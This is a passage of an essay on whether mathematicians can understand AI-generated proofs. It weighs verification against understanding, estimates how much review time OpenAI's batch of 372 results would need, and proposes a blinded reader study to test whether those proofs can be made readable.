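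Peter Scholze's example, which Xena repeats, is the best evidence for this position. Mathematicians classify equations called elliptic curves by a number called the rank, and curves of high rank are very hard to find. When Elkies and Klagsbrun found one of rank 29, they also explained it geometrically. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 were given only as equations. They broke the record, but in Scholze's words, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

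The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Huiberts wanted to know whether a claim was true but didn't argue that mathematics needs nothing more, and Ellenberg's complaint isn't that the theorem might be false. Benjamin Friedman holds both positions in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and doesn't think he knows them until he has studied the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász wants both knowledge and understanding to grow, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

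The harder disagreement is about whether people can keep up. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work, all of which takes scarce attention. They call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" and expect that people will not be able to keep up.

A rough calculation makes this look less hopeless. OpenAI's papers offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and Friedman reports that the models spent an average of three hours on each result. If an expert needed five days per problem, all 372 would take about 1,900 working days, or eight years for one person. A few hundred mathematicians could finish in a week or two. But five days may be far too optimistic, since Tao is an exceptional mathematician who already knew the problem well. Many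 of the 372 problems may have no such expert with time to spare. More results also arrived in November.

### Testing whether readability can be recovered routinely

The successful cases don't show how often this works, because people rarely write about proofs they gave up on. A fair test would start with perhaps 50 proofs drawn at random from a release like OpenAI's. For each proof, a model would write one explanation by itself and an expert would write another with a model's help. The researchers would record the hours spent and every proof the expert abandoned.

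The readers should be mathematicians from neighbouring fields who haven't seen the result. In half of the expositions, the researchers would secretly replace an essential step with one that fails, using Lean to confirm the failure. Readers would decide whether the argument holds. They would know that about half of the arguments were broken, so Lean's verification of the original theorem couldn't help them.

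Readers should also use the proof, since catching errors is only part of understanding. For example, they could say where it needs a particular assumption, or adapt it to a related theorem, as Tao's rewriting did for the Phelps-Rodriguez conjecture. Lean could check many of their answers. Comparing these readers with a group given only the theorem and the Lean code would show how much the exposition added.

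If readers did about as well on most of the 50 as they do with human proofs of similar difficulty, mathematicians could let models find proofs in any form and expect to understand them later. If only the experts' expositions worked, the supply of experts would limit how many proofs people could understand, much as DeMillo and Lipton fear. If the models' own expositions worked too, producing a readable proof might take little more work than producing the proof alone.
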